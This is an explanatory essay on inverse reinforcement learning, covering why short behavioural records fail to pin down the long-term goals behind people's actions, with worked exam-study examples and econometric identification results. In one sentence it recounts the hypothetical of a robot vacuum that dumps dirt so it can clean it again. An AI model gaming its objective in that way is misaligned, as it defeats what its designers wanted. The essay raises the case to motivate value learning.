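# Why inverse reinforcement learning struggles when observed behaviour only covers short action sequences

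## Inferring values from behaviour, and the argument about short records

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine learning methods for inferring what a person, animal or machine values from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical measure of success, called the reward, and the system learns to maximise it. IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Biologists have since used IRL to study animals, and engineers have used it to teach machines tasks from demonstrations.

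Some AI safety researchers want to use inverse reinforcement learning to teach machines what people care about. The obvious data source is the enormous stock of recorded human behaviour. Most of these records either cover many people briefly or cover long periods but only what people do online. Yet many actions only make sense as steps in a plan that runs for months. How much such records can reveal about the values behind the plan depends on mathematical details, so the definitions come first.

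### States, actions and rewards

A student with an exam in ten days decides every evening whether to study or rest. Her state is everything about her situation that is relevant to the decision, which here is the number of chapters she knows and the number of evenings left. Her actions are studying and resting. The transition function gives the probability of each next state. For example, an evening of study might add a chapter with probability 0.8, while an evening of rest adds none. The reward function gives each state and action a number for how much she values it at that moment, perhaps −1 for an evening of study, 0 for an evening of rest and 4 for having passed the exam. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states she actually passes through and the actions she takes in them.

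Rewards that lie in the future usually count for less. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the worth of a reward once for each step of delay. At 0.95 a day, an exam ten days off keeps about 60% of its worth, and one a hundred days off keeps less than 1%. The total discounted reward that the student expects from a given state onward is the continuation value of that state. To value an action, she adds what it brings now to the discounted continuation value of wherever it leads:

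Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected continuation value of the next state)

Here, s is the state, a is the action, R is the reward function and γ is the discount factor. Suppose it is the last evening and she is one chapter short of a pass. Resting has a value of 0. Studying has an immediate reward of −1 and gives her a 0.8 chance of a pass worth 4 the next day, so its value is −1 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 4 = 2.04.

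A flawless agent would study every time. People are not flawless, and much work in IRL therefore assumes softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality: better actions are more likely but never certain, with odds that grow exponentially in their value. In the notation of Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of action a in state s is

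P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / (sum of exp(β Q(s, a′)) over all available actions a′)

The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. With β = 1, the student studies on that last evening about 88% of the time.

### From actions back to rewards

An observer can see what the student does and knows how studying affects her chances, but has to infer her reward function. Russell's 1998 statement of this problem sets demanding requirements: measurements of the agent's behaviour "over time, in a variety of circumstances", measurements of what the agent perceives, and a model of its environment.

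In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem the form that the rest of the discussion relies on. Their observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function before seeing any behaviour, and updates it with each observed action. They made two assumptions about the agent. It tries to maximise its total reward, with softmax errors, and its policy stays the same over time. The second assumption means that, once a reward function is fixed, each action depends only on the state in which the agent takes it, so the observer can simply multiply the probabilities:

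P(R | observed states and actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₀ | s₀, R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of the reward function given the data. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The probabilities of moving from one state to the next drop out because they do not depend on what the agent values.

Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a pass is worth 4 to the student or only 1. If a pass is worth 1, studying on the last evening has a value of −0.24, and she would do it about 44% of the time. Seeing her study once shifts the odds to two to one in favour of 4. Seeing her do so before three such exams shifts them to about eight to one.

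The prior in the formula has a substantial influence on the result when data are thin, and it can encode expectations about plans. For planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir suggested a prior under which most states have low or negative rewards and a few, the goals, have high ones. The formula also has one factor for each observed action, but each factor contains Q, which includes everything the agent expects to gain afterwards, including gains after the observer has stopped watching.

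The formula also needs a rule connecting values to choices, such as softmax choice, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. A behavioural model is misspecified when its assumptions exclude the way the agent really chooses. In Russell's (2022) chess example from *If We Succeed*, an observer who assumed perfect rationality would see a player make a losing move and conclude that the player wanted to lose. Skalse and Abate think some misspecification is unavoidable in practice, because a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

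### Why learn values at all

Russell's interest in using IRL for safety comes from a worry about writing the objective down explicitly. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. A programmer can fix the instruction for a narrow device, but they doubted that anyone could explicitly state human preferences for a system that acts powerfully across many domains. Even translating an entire body of law literally into a utility function, they pointed out, is far beyond current abilities. They suggested that IRL "may offer a viable approach".

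Russell later built a wider programme on the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he sets out three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. He counts commands, requests, permissions and failures to act as behaviour too.

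Inferring people's values differs from copying their behaviour. A system that imitates people needs to match their actions, and Skalse and Abate note that for this purpose it does not fundamentally matter whether the inferred preferences are the true ones, provided they help with the imitation. It matters a great deal for a system meant to act on people's behalf, because that system will do things no human has demonstrated. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a toy example. A person can make two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, while a robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48, so when she works alone she makes two paperclips. A robot that followed her example and made only paperclips would produce 90, worth 46.8 to her, whereas one that knew her values would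 make 50 of each, worth 50.

The machine also should not adopt the person's reward function as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that people's morning behaviour often shows a desire for coffee, which the robot should learn about without coming to want coffee itself. They also relax the assumption that the person behaves as if nobody were watching, so that she can teach the robot and it can ask questions. Passively collected records lack this help because the people in them were going about their lives, not teaching a machine.

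### Window length, number of windows and planning horizon

A window is an unbroken run of states and actions that the observer sees. Its length is the number of steps it covers, which is separate from the number of windows in the data set, whether one or a billion. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses N for the number of trajectories and Tᵢ for the length of each. The planning horizon is a third quantity, how far ahead the agent looks when it chooses. Either a fixed end date or the discount factor sets it.

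The student example shows that the number of windows, their length, and how far ahead people plan can vary independently. Observing ten thousand students for one evening each gives ten thousand windows of length one, while observing one student for ten evenings gives a single window of length ten. In either case, the students may be planning as far as the exam, as far as a career, or only as far as bedtime. Adding another ten thousand students would give a more precise estimate of how students spend an evening, but it would not lengthen any window or change how far ahead anyone plans.

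Receding-horizon controllers, used in control engineering, are a clearer example. Such a controller plans many steps ahead, carries out only the first action, then makes a new plan from the new state. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) examines how to infer such a controller's objective from its observed behaviour. Each observed action comes from a separate planning problem, so a record can be a thousand steps long and still contain only the first action of every plan.

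People complicate the inference because their planning horizon seems to vary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) draws on earlier experiments in which a weighted combination of strategies with different planning depths fitted people's choices in a three-stage task better than any single strategy did. The paper's own model treats each decision as a mixture of shallower and deeper planning, with weights that depend on the state. An observer therefore cannot infer the horizon from the length of the record, and may not be justified in assuming that a person has only one.

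### The argument of Steinhardt and Evans

In 2017 the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans published a blog post about what can go wrong when IRL uses a misspecified model of the agent. They thought IRL was a promising way to learn human values, and they saw the appeal of its data. Most machine learning at the time needed people to label examples for each task, whereas IRL can in principle use any record of human behaviour, from Facebook's logs, with their trillions of data points, to videos and history books. But they worried about what an algorithm would conclude from these records.

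They described three things about an agent that an observer can get wrong. The first is what the agent did or could have done. A video of two pilots is not divided into states and actions, and if one of them hits back at an attacker by reflex, somebody has to decide whether that counts as an action that reveals his values. The second is what the agent knew. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. The third is the agent's long-term plans, which are hard to infer from short records.

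Steinhardt and Evans's one worked simulation, which they present as a case of human bias, also shows how much an inference can depend on when the observer stops watching. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last possible day. Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian IRL on her choices day by day, with the cost of the work fixed at 1. One version of the algorithm assumed that she was optimal apart from softmax noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that finishing the task was worth less to her than the work would cost, so an observer who stopped there would have been confident of the wrong answer. When she did finish, its estimate jumped back to about where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second version allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a person gives immediate costs so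 much weight that she keeps postponing what she fully intends to do. This version never became confident that she didn't care about finishing.

The post does not number the steps of its argument about long-term plans, but they fall into this order:

1. Many human actions serve distant goals. People put up with long runs of unpleasant activity for the sake of something later, as when a student works every night to do well on a test. Russell makes a related point about the structure of behaviour: someone writing an essay has committed to the essay, then to its introduction, then to a sentence, and each keystroke sits at the bottom of several such hierarchies at once.

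2. The available data are mostly short or partial. Internet services hold brief snapshots of a huge number of people, and it is uncommon for anyone to follow one person exhaustively over a long period. A few companies, such as Google and Facebook, do have years of data on the same individuals, but only on what those individuals did online.

3. Such data fit several accounts of the goal. If two people do different things on the same evening, they may have different plans, or they may be at different stages of the same plan. An evening at a desk is compatible with love of the subject, fear of failing and hope of an internship.

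4. Training for predictive accuracy does not choose the right account. A learning algorithm earns its score by predicting recorded actions. A large change in what it assumes about someone's values may alter those predictions very little, and the longer the goal takes to arrive, the smaller the difference may be. A slight error elsewhere in the model can then be enough to put a badly wrong reward function ahead.

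Together these suggest that an IRL system trained on ordinary behavioural records could predict people's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans concluded only that more careful ways of building the model might be necessary.

They distinguished this from a deeper difficulty, which they illustrated with Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of real and hypothetical circumstances. They thought the theory might still be false, because addiction would produce the same behaviour. A longer record would not help with Bob, though it might well help with the student.

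Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later republished the post in a series on value learning, qualified the second premise. He wrote that having only short-term data on each person would not be a problem for someone who had the entire human policy. That policy covers every state a person could be in, however late in the plan, rather than only the states someone observed and recorded.

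## When short records are as good as long ones

In the standard model of Bayesian IRL, the length of a window makes no difference, even though a short record might seem to hide the plan. An observer can learn exactly as much from a thousand separate evenings as from a thousand evenings in a row, provided that four conditions hold. These conditions are demanding, and the problems with short records arise when they don't hold.

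### Cutting up a long record

In Ramachandran and Amir's formula, each action in a trajectory contributes one factor to the posterior. If we cut a 1,000-step trajectory into one-step windows, shuffle them and discard any labels that show their order, the posterior stays the same. Each window still holds one state and one action, so it contributes the same factor as before, and the factors can be multiplied in any order.

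*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the transition probabilities cancel out of the posterior, so it doesn't matter that the observer no longer knows which state followed which. An observer who didn't already know how the environment works would need each window to include the next state as well, which is still only one step.

A single step can still carry information about a plan, because its factor in the likelihood depends on what the agent expects to gain later. When the student decides whether to study on the last evening, her choice is evidence of how much she values the exam, even though the observer never sees it.

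Researchers in the field take it for granted that short records can be as good as long ones. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count it as an advantage of Bayesian IRL that the data can be "non-contiguous state action pairs". Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, describes the usual data set as a collection of independent one-step transitions from a single expert, both in IRL and in dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from decisions made over time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a method for recovering rewards from such data. A classifier first estimates how likely each action is in each state. A series of regressions then works out long-run values by linking each state to the one that followed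 it, and neither stage requires two consecutive decisions by the same agent.

### The four conditions

Without any assumptions, an action could depend on everything that has happened to the agent so far, and on that particular agent's reward function:

P(aₜ | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, Rᵢ)

Here, i labels the agent. Replacing this probability with P(aₜ | sₜ, R) assumes that the current state summarises the past and that every agent has the same R. Calculating it requires a correct rule connecting values to choices. The data can favour the true reward function over a rival only if the two predict different choices in some recorded state. The exam example shows what happens when one of these assumptions fails. In it, an evening of study has a reward of −1, an evening of rest 0 and a pass 4.

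The recorded state has to contain everything the agent acts on, including progress in the plan and the time left before any deadline. If the student expects to make the best choice on later evenings, she studies 88% of the time on the last evening but only 58% of the time with two evenings left, because she could still study tomorrow. Suppose the record shows how many chapters she knows but not the date of the exam, and the observer treats every evening as the last. If all the windows come from evenings with two left, the observer will conclude that a pass is worth about 1.8 to her, and more windows of the same kind will only make the observer more confident in that estimate. A long window would help here because it would run up to the exam, so the observer could count back to work out how many evenings were left.

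Real records often lack things the agent knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that in healthcare this can make a good decision look bad. Their method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal, and they applied it to simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and data from intensive care. It estimates how much could be missing, but doesn't establish what was missing. Plans are probably harder to record than medical observations, since they are mostly in people's heads. For Russell's essay writer, the state would have to include her commitments to the essay, the introduction and the sentence, but a snapshot of her screen shows at most her commitment to the sentence.

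All the windows also have to come from agents with the same reward function. Suppose half the students value a pass at 4 and the other half don't care about it. On the last evening, those who care study 88% of the time and the others 27%, for an average of 58%. An observer who fits one reward function to everybody will infer that a pass is worth about 1.7, although no student values it at that. A class where everyone values a pass at 4 and has two evenings left would also average 58%.

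The windows must cover situations in which rival reward functions predict different choices. For a long-term plan, these tend to be situations where the plan succeeds, fails or becomes unnecessary. Suppose every window shows a last evening on which the student is one chapter short. A student who only wants to pass would study 88% of the time, but so would one who doesn't care about passing and gets a reward of 2.04 from enjoying an evening of study. No number of such windows can distinguish the two. Windows showing evenings when the student already knows every chapter could, because the one who only wants to pass would then study 27% of the time and the one who enjoys studying would still study 88% of the time.

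Finally, the observer's model of how the agent chooses has to be right. Suppose the student gives tonight's effort twice the weight she would give it on reflection. She then studies 74% of the time, and an observer who assumes ordinary softmax choice will infer that a pass is worth about 2.7. This error may not show up in the data. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability fits some reward function under softmax choice, but that reward function may not be the agent's own.

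A longer window can fill in information missing from the recorded state, and it links several choices to one person. It improves coverage only if it includes new kinds of situations. It doesn't by itself correct a wrong model of choice, although it may expose one, as in Alice's paper.

### What the whole policy would require

This argument fits Shah's remark that short-term data would be no problem for someone with the entire human policy. The entire policy leaves no gaps in coverage, and if it belongs to one person, nobody else's values get mixed in. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes such a policy as a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations. Because the table lists sequences of observations and not just current states, it also captures most of what a recorded state might leave out, such as a deadline the person read about last week.

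Nobody could compile such a table just by watching people. If a person made only one yes-or-no observation each evening, there would be more than a billion possible sequences after thirty evenings, and she would live through only one of them. To fill in the rest, an experimenter would have to put her into situations she has never been in, with false memories of how she got there. A person with a different past might also have different values, and then the table would describe many people instead of one. So Shah is right in principle, but his remark offers little reassurance about real records.

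Even the full table wouldn't settle which model of choice is right. Christiano called inferring what a human wants from their complete policy the "easy goal inference problem", and he thought it was still wide open. He argued that people aren't rational agents with some noise added, and that a model that predicts them perfectly doesn't show which of their choices are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle the matter either.

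A milder ambiguity would remain even if people did follow softmax choice exactly. Kang sets out a result from econometrics: with a known discount factor and known transitions, the policy fixes the reward function only up to changes of the form

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × (expected Φ of the next state)

where Φ gives each state any number at all. What the agent gains from Φ in one state, she has already paid for on the way in, so the additions cancel along any path except for an amount that depends on where she started. Her choices stay the same. Researchers remove this ambiguity by restricting the form of the reward function or by fixing part of it in advance. In John Rust's 1987 model of when a bus company replaces its engines, the known cost of a new engine does this job. The exam example relies on the assumption that an evening of study is worth the same to the student however much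 she already knows. The ambiguity is harmless for comparing policies in the same environment, but it can matter if the environment or the discount factor changes.

### Coverage and the set of compatible rewards

Real records have gaps, so it helps to identify all the reward functions that remain possible instead of picking one. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) do this in *Offline Inverse RL* for records that the observer cannot add to. Their feasible set contains every reward function under which no policy earns more expected total reward than the expert's. They assume the expert never makes mistakes, which makes the effect of coverage easy to see.

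Let e be the student's reward for an evening of study and w the worth of a pass, with rest still at 0. If a flawless student studies on the last evening when she is one chapter short, then studying must be at least as good for her as resting:

e + 0.76w ≥ 0

The true values, e = −1 and w = 4, satisfy this inequality. So do e = 2 and w = 0, and even e = 5 and w = −3, which would mean that she loves studying and would rather fail. Watching more evenings like this one would only give the observer the same inequality again. But suppose the observer once sees her rest on a last evening when she already knows every chapter. Studying could not have improved her chances, so her choice shows that she doesn't enjoy it for its own sake. This means e ≤ 0, which rules out the last two pairs of values. Together, the two inequalities imply that she values a pass at least 1.3 times as much as she dislikes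 an evening of study.

Here the observer knew where both actions led. Lazzati and colleagues consider the case where the record doesn't fully show this. To compute the feasible set, the observer must know what would have followed the actions the expert did not take. If some actions never appear in the record, even infinitely many samples are compatible with many different models of the environment, and the observer cannot learn the feasible set. The observer can still learn a smaller set, of reward functions that explain the behaviour under every remaining model, and a larger set, of those that explain it under at least one. More data of the same kind will improve the estimates of both sets but won't make the sets equal. They are equal when the record covers every state and action.

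They also prove a result they call "A Bitter Lesson", for records containing only the expert's own behaviour. Every reward function in the smaller set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. If a student always studies, an observer can be sure only of explanations in which studying is at least as pleasant as resting. The true explanation, that she dislikes studying and does it for the exam, remains possible, but the observer can't establish it without knowing what happens to someone who rests, because she might have passed anyway. If the observer learns that resting leads to a different outcome, the smaller set can include reward functions under which studying is less pleasant. This seems to me the most damaging result for using short records to learn about plans, because plans often consist of things people would rather not do.

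A reward function is either in the feasible set or outside it. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses degrees of compatibility instead. A reward function is more compatible with the behaviour the closer the expert comes to the best possible performance under it. When the data cover only some situations, the observer must still allow for every environment that fits the record. In the paper's guarantee for fixed data sets, the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest situation that the data cover. If that situation turns up once in a million records instead of once in a thousand, the guarantee requires about a thousand times as much data.

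*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines data from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far they fall short of the best policy. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of compatible rewards. It is certain to shrink the set if the new demonstrator is close enough to optimal and spends enough time on states and actions that nobody has shown before. With the right coverage, the observer can approximately recover the rewards compatible with optimal behaviour even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Many ordinary people in varied situations could therefore be more useful than one expert in a few. However, the method requires a known limit on each person's errors, which passively collected records don't supply.

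An experiment in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates coverage from the amount of data. The method learns rewards for many tasks together, and the experimenters deleted observations from the tasks most informative about one component of the reward. As a control, they deleted the same number of observations without targeting those tasks. The error in the targeted component grew steadily as they deleted more, and the extra error relative to the control was concentrated in that component. Counting visits to a state is therefore not enough to measure coverage, because a state can appear often in the data without any of those visits providing information about the relevant part of the reward.

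A method can sometimes make up for thin coverage by learning from related choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reports simulations with 2,500 trajectories. As the number of available actions rose from 5 to 40, observations of the one action whose reward was known in advance fell from about 6,400 to 800. With 40 actions, an older method that relied on those observations had a mean squared error above 4, while the new one, which learned from all the actions, stayed below 0.5. Its guarantee still requires the data to cover every situation that the reference behaviour would lead to, and the bound on its error grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for a discount factor γ of 0.95 and 100 for 0.99.

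## What happens after the window ends

An observer who knows that a student has an exam coming can work out what an evening of study leads to. For any guess about how much she values a pass, the observer can calculate her continuation value, which is what she expects to gain after the window ends, and check whether her choices fit. Short windows often don't allow this, because a week of someone's evenings at a desk may not reveal whether they lead to an exam, a novel or a job application. What the person expects to gain after that week then becomes another unknown. Under softmax choice, the observer can assume a larger future gain and correspondingly less enjoyment of the work without changing any prediction about the week.

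### Enjoying the work or wanting the result

With β = 1, taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives

log [P(work) / P(rest)] = R(work) − R(rest) + γ × (expected continuation value after work − expected continuation value after rest)

An observer can estimate the log-odds on the left side by counting evenings. The right side is the difference in immediate reward plus the difference in what comes later, and the observer learns only the sum.

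Suppose Clara and Daniel each work rather than rest on 88% of evenings, which makes the log-odds of working 2. Let γ be 1, so that later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Clara values an evening of work 2 more than rest and expects no later benefit from it. Daniel values it 1 less than rest, but each evening of work leaves him 3 better off later. Someone who valued work 8 less than rest but gained 10 later would also choose it 88% of the time.

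More windows of this kind improve the observer's estimate of the total but give no information about how it splits. The standard error of the log-odds falls from about 0.3 with a hundred windows to 0.003 with a million, at which point the observer is almost certain that the total is 2.

An evening with nothing left to gain would distinguish Clara from Daniel, just as it would distinguish the student who enjoyed studying from the one who wanted a pass. Clara would still work 88% of the time and Daniel only 27%. But if Daniel's plan takes six months, a one-week window at a random time during it has only about a 4% chance of including the last day. The observer would also have to recognise that day as the last.

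### A free number for every state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how far this freedom extends. Their agent makes softmax choices and expects to go on making them. It also gets a small bonus for varying its behaviour, which is what makes softmax choice optimal for it. Econometricians use nearly the same formulas for people whose passing moods add a random amount to the appeal of each option. For such an agent, the log-probability of an action is its value minus the value of the state, log P(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is the continuation value. Writing Q out in full and rearranging gives

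R(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

The paper's first theorem shows that V can be any function of the state. For any observed policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and any choice of one number per state, the formula produces exactly one reward function. An agent with that reward function will follow the observed policy, and its continuation values will be the chosen numbers. Most of the proof deals with this last claim, which isn't obvious because continuation values have to be consistent with each other from one state to the next.

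We can also see this by counting. In an environment with 1,000 states and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 5,000 numbers. The policy supplies only 4,000 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 1,000 free numbers, one for each state. Kang describes this ambiguity with the function Φ, the difference between two choices of continuation values. In Cao and colleagues' interpretation, once the policy is known, the only thing the observer still doesn't know about the reward function is what the agent expects from the future.

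One allowed choice is to set V to zero everywhere. The reward for each action is then the logarithm of its probability, and the agent does no planning. So any softmax policy, even one produced by a farsighted person, also fits someone who considers only immediate reward. For example, a runner who trains for years to finish a marathon behaves exactly like one who gets the right amount of pleasure from running each morning.

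Cao and colleagues argue that many methods in the popular maximum entropy family of IRL make this choice without stating it. These methods assume that the probability of a trajectory grows exponentially with its total reward. I would qualify that, because much depends on where the trajectory stops. In a deterministic environment, the same formula describes an agent who does plan ahead, as Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provided that the trajectory runs to the agent's horizon. If an observer applies the formula to a window, it describes an agent who plans only as far as the end of the window.

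### Records that stop before the plan does

Econometricians have studied this problem because their data on careers, families and firms rarely cover a whole life. They call a data set a "short panel" if it follows individuals for less time than they plan ahead.

A longer window helps, but how much it helps depends on the agent's patience. Suppose that every action has a certain outcome. If we add up the formula above along a window of L steps, the values of the states in the middle cancel:

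total discounted reward in the window = discounted sum of the actions' log-probabilities + V(first state) − γᴸ × V(first state after the window)

Comparing two windows that start in the same state removes V(first state) as well. The remaining unknown is the difference between the values of their end states, multiplied by γᴸ. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95 a day, this multiplier is 0.70 after a week and 0.01 after 90 days, so an observer can learn nearly everything about the choices at the start of a three-month record. For someone with a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the multiplier is still 0.99 after 90 days, so a three-month record is hardly better than a week's.

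*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2013) counts the unknowns in a more general setting, where outcomes are uncertain and rewards may change over time. It assumes the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random part of people's choices, and it sets the reward for one action, such as rest, to zero in every state and period. The rewards for the other actions then depend on quantities the observer can measure and on the continuation values of the states people can reach just after the record ends. The number of undetermined rewards is at most the number of these states minus one. One is subtracted because adding the same amount to the value of every one of these states changes nobody's choices.

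If the student can end the window knowing from zero to ten chapters, there are eleven final states and up to ten free numbers. If her plans also depend on her savings, split into ten bands, and her health, split into five, there are 550 final states and up to 549 free numbers. The number of people in the data set doesn't affect these counts.

One simple fix is to set the continuation values at the end of the record to zero, as if everyone's plans stopped when the observer did. Arcidiacono and Miller call the drawback "crippling", because the estimated rewards then depend on the length of the record. Daniel looks like Clara if the record of his evenings stops just before his plan pays off, but he turns out to dislike the work if it runs a little longer and includes an evening with nothing left to gain, even though his feelings about work were the same throughout.

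### Which predictions survive

An observer who can't tell Clara from Daniel can still predict some things about them. This table shows how often each would work tonight after various changes.

| Change | Clara (likes work by 2) | Daniel (dislikes work by 1, gains 3 later) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 88% |
| A one-off bonus worth 1 for working tonight | 95% | 95% |
| Work brings half as much later | 88% | 62% |
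| Work brings nothing later | 88% | 27% |
| Feelings about work become half as strong | 73% | 92% |

The bonus adds 1 to the log-odds whatever produced the original 2, so the observer can predict its effect without knowing why Clara or Daniel works. If work leads to something different, only Daniel's log-odds change. Halving the strength of their feelings about work makes Clara less likely to work and Daniel more likely, because she loses half of her reason to work and he loses half of his reason not to.

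The general results follow the same pattern. In the published version of their paper, Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) prove that a short panel is enough to predict how people would respond to a temporary policy change that affects payoffs, even though it isn't enough to determine the payoffs. Responses to a permanent change are harder to predict because the change would also alter what people do after the record ends, when the observer has no data on their choices. A short panel generally isn't enough to predict the effects of changes in the transition function, unless the problem has a form of the finite dependence described below and the observer knows the payoffs of the actions that create it.

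Some of these limits would remain even if the observer had the whole policy. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, study the case where agents have an infinite horizon and the observer knows their choice probabilities in every state. The observer can then predict the effect of adding a prespecified amount to a payoff or removing an option. The observer can predict the effects of other payoff changes only under restrictive conditions, which researchers have to check in the data. A subsidy that cuts a cost by 10%, for example, usually doesn't meet these conditions, because the observer doesn't know the original cost.

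Kalouptsidi and colleagues' application to American farmland shows how much this can matter. Landowners decide whether to plant crops, and switching a field from one use to another is costly, so each decision affects later ones. An earlier model by Scott set some of the switching costs to zero, for lack of better information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on farmland resale prices, which they treat as a measure of continuation value, and these data led them to reject the zeros. The two models predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, much like a fertiliser tax. Most human plans have no resale price, so an observer usually couldn't check assumptions about people's goals in this way.

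It may be better to report a range than to rely on an arbitrary zero. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on a prediction from mild assumptions, such as positive costs of entering a market. They revisited a 2007 study of export subsidies, which had found that net returns were highest from subsidising export revenue and lowest from subsidising the cost of starting to export. That ranking held under weaker assumptions than the original study's, but it still depended on assuming that a firm recovers the same amount in every state when it stops exporting. Without that assumption, subsidising the cost of starting to export could be the best option.

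The same approach would let an observer put bounds on how much Daniel expects to gain from work and how much he dislikes it. If the observer assumes that he doesn't enjoy work more than rest, he must expect to gain at least 2 from it. If the observer also assumes that he can't gain more than 5, he dislikes work by at most 3. The bounds are only as good as these assumptions, but the approach does make the assumptions explicit.

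### Choices whose effects wear off

Sometimes the observer doesn't need to know what the future is worth, because two choices can lead to the same future. Arcidiacono and Miller call this finite dependence. After either choice, some sequence of actions brings the person to the same state, or to the same probabilities of being in each state, within a fixed number of steps. Everything after that point is worth the same on both paths, so it cancels out when the observer compares the two choices. The person doesn't have to follow either path, as long as the observer knows how likely the relevant choices would be along the way.

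An irreversible decision to quit is the easiest case. Suppose that all the students on a course are alike, that they can leave for good at the start of any month, and that leaving is worth 0. In March, 88% of them stay. In April, 95% of the remaining students stay. Since only 5% leave in April, being on the course at the start of that month must be worth −log 0.05, or about 3. The log-odds of staying in March are about 2, and they equal the value of March's classes plus the value of being on the course in April. March's classes must therefore be worth about −1. Two months of data are enough to separate the students' dislike of the classes from the value they place on continuing, even if the course runs for years.

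Actions that reset the situation work in a similar way. If a bus company replaces an engine next month, it will have a new engine whatever it did this month, so the effects of this month's decision end there. If the effects take several steps to wear off, the window has to be correspondingly longer.

The calculation for the course depends on knowing what quitting is worth. Suppose that students who leave in April can keep a certificate worth 2, while those who leave in March get nothing. Being on the course in April is then worth 5, and a month of classes in March is worth −3 instead of −1, but the choices are exactly the same as before. Arcidiacono and Miller state explicitly that finite dependence recovers payoffs under only some assumptions about the value of the reference action. Zero may be a reasonable assumption for a firm that closes down, but a student who leaves a course goes on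 to do something else, and the value of that is another continuation value.

Plans that build up gradually can also have finite dependence. In one of Arcidiacono and Miller's examples, people gain experience from temporary jobs, and the chance of getting a job changes between periods. Suppose the chance is 20% this year and 40% next year. Someone who applies this year and stays at home next year has a 20% chance of gaining a year's experience. Someone who stays at home this year and applies next year with probability one half has the same chance, so their prospects are the same after two years.

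This comparison reveals the value of working only if the observer makes further assumptions, for instance that payoffs don't change over time and that staying at home is worth nothing. The resulting formula divides by 1 − γ, which makes sense because a very patient person hardly cares whether they do a job this year or next, so their choice between the two orders reveals very little.

When the window is short and the plan is long, this division can make the method useless. For example, suppose a student either studies each evening, which always adds one chapter, or rests, which changes nothing. If her discount factor is 0.95 a day, errors in the measured log-odds grow by a factor of 20. If it is 0.95 a year, 1 − γ is only about 0.00014 a day, and the errors grow by a factor of about 7,000. If the log-odds are 2, reducing their standard error to 0.01 would take about 95,000 observations of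 the same state, and the resulting error in the estimate of how much she dislikes studying would still be about 70, when the true value is 1. Unlimited data would in principle remove this error, but a tiny mistake in the model of how she chooses would have the same effect as a large error in the data, and more data wouldn't correct it.

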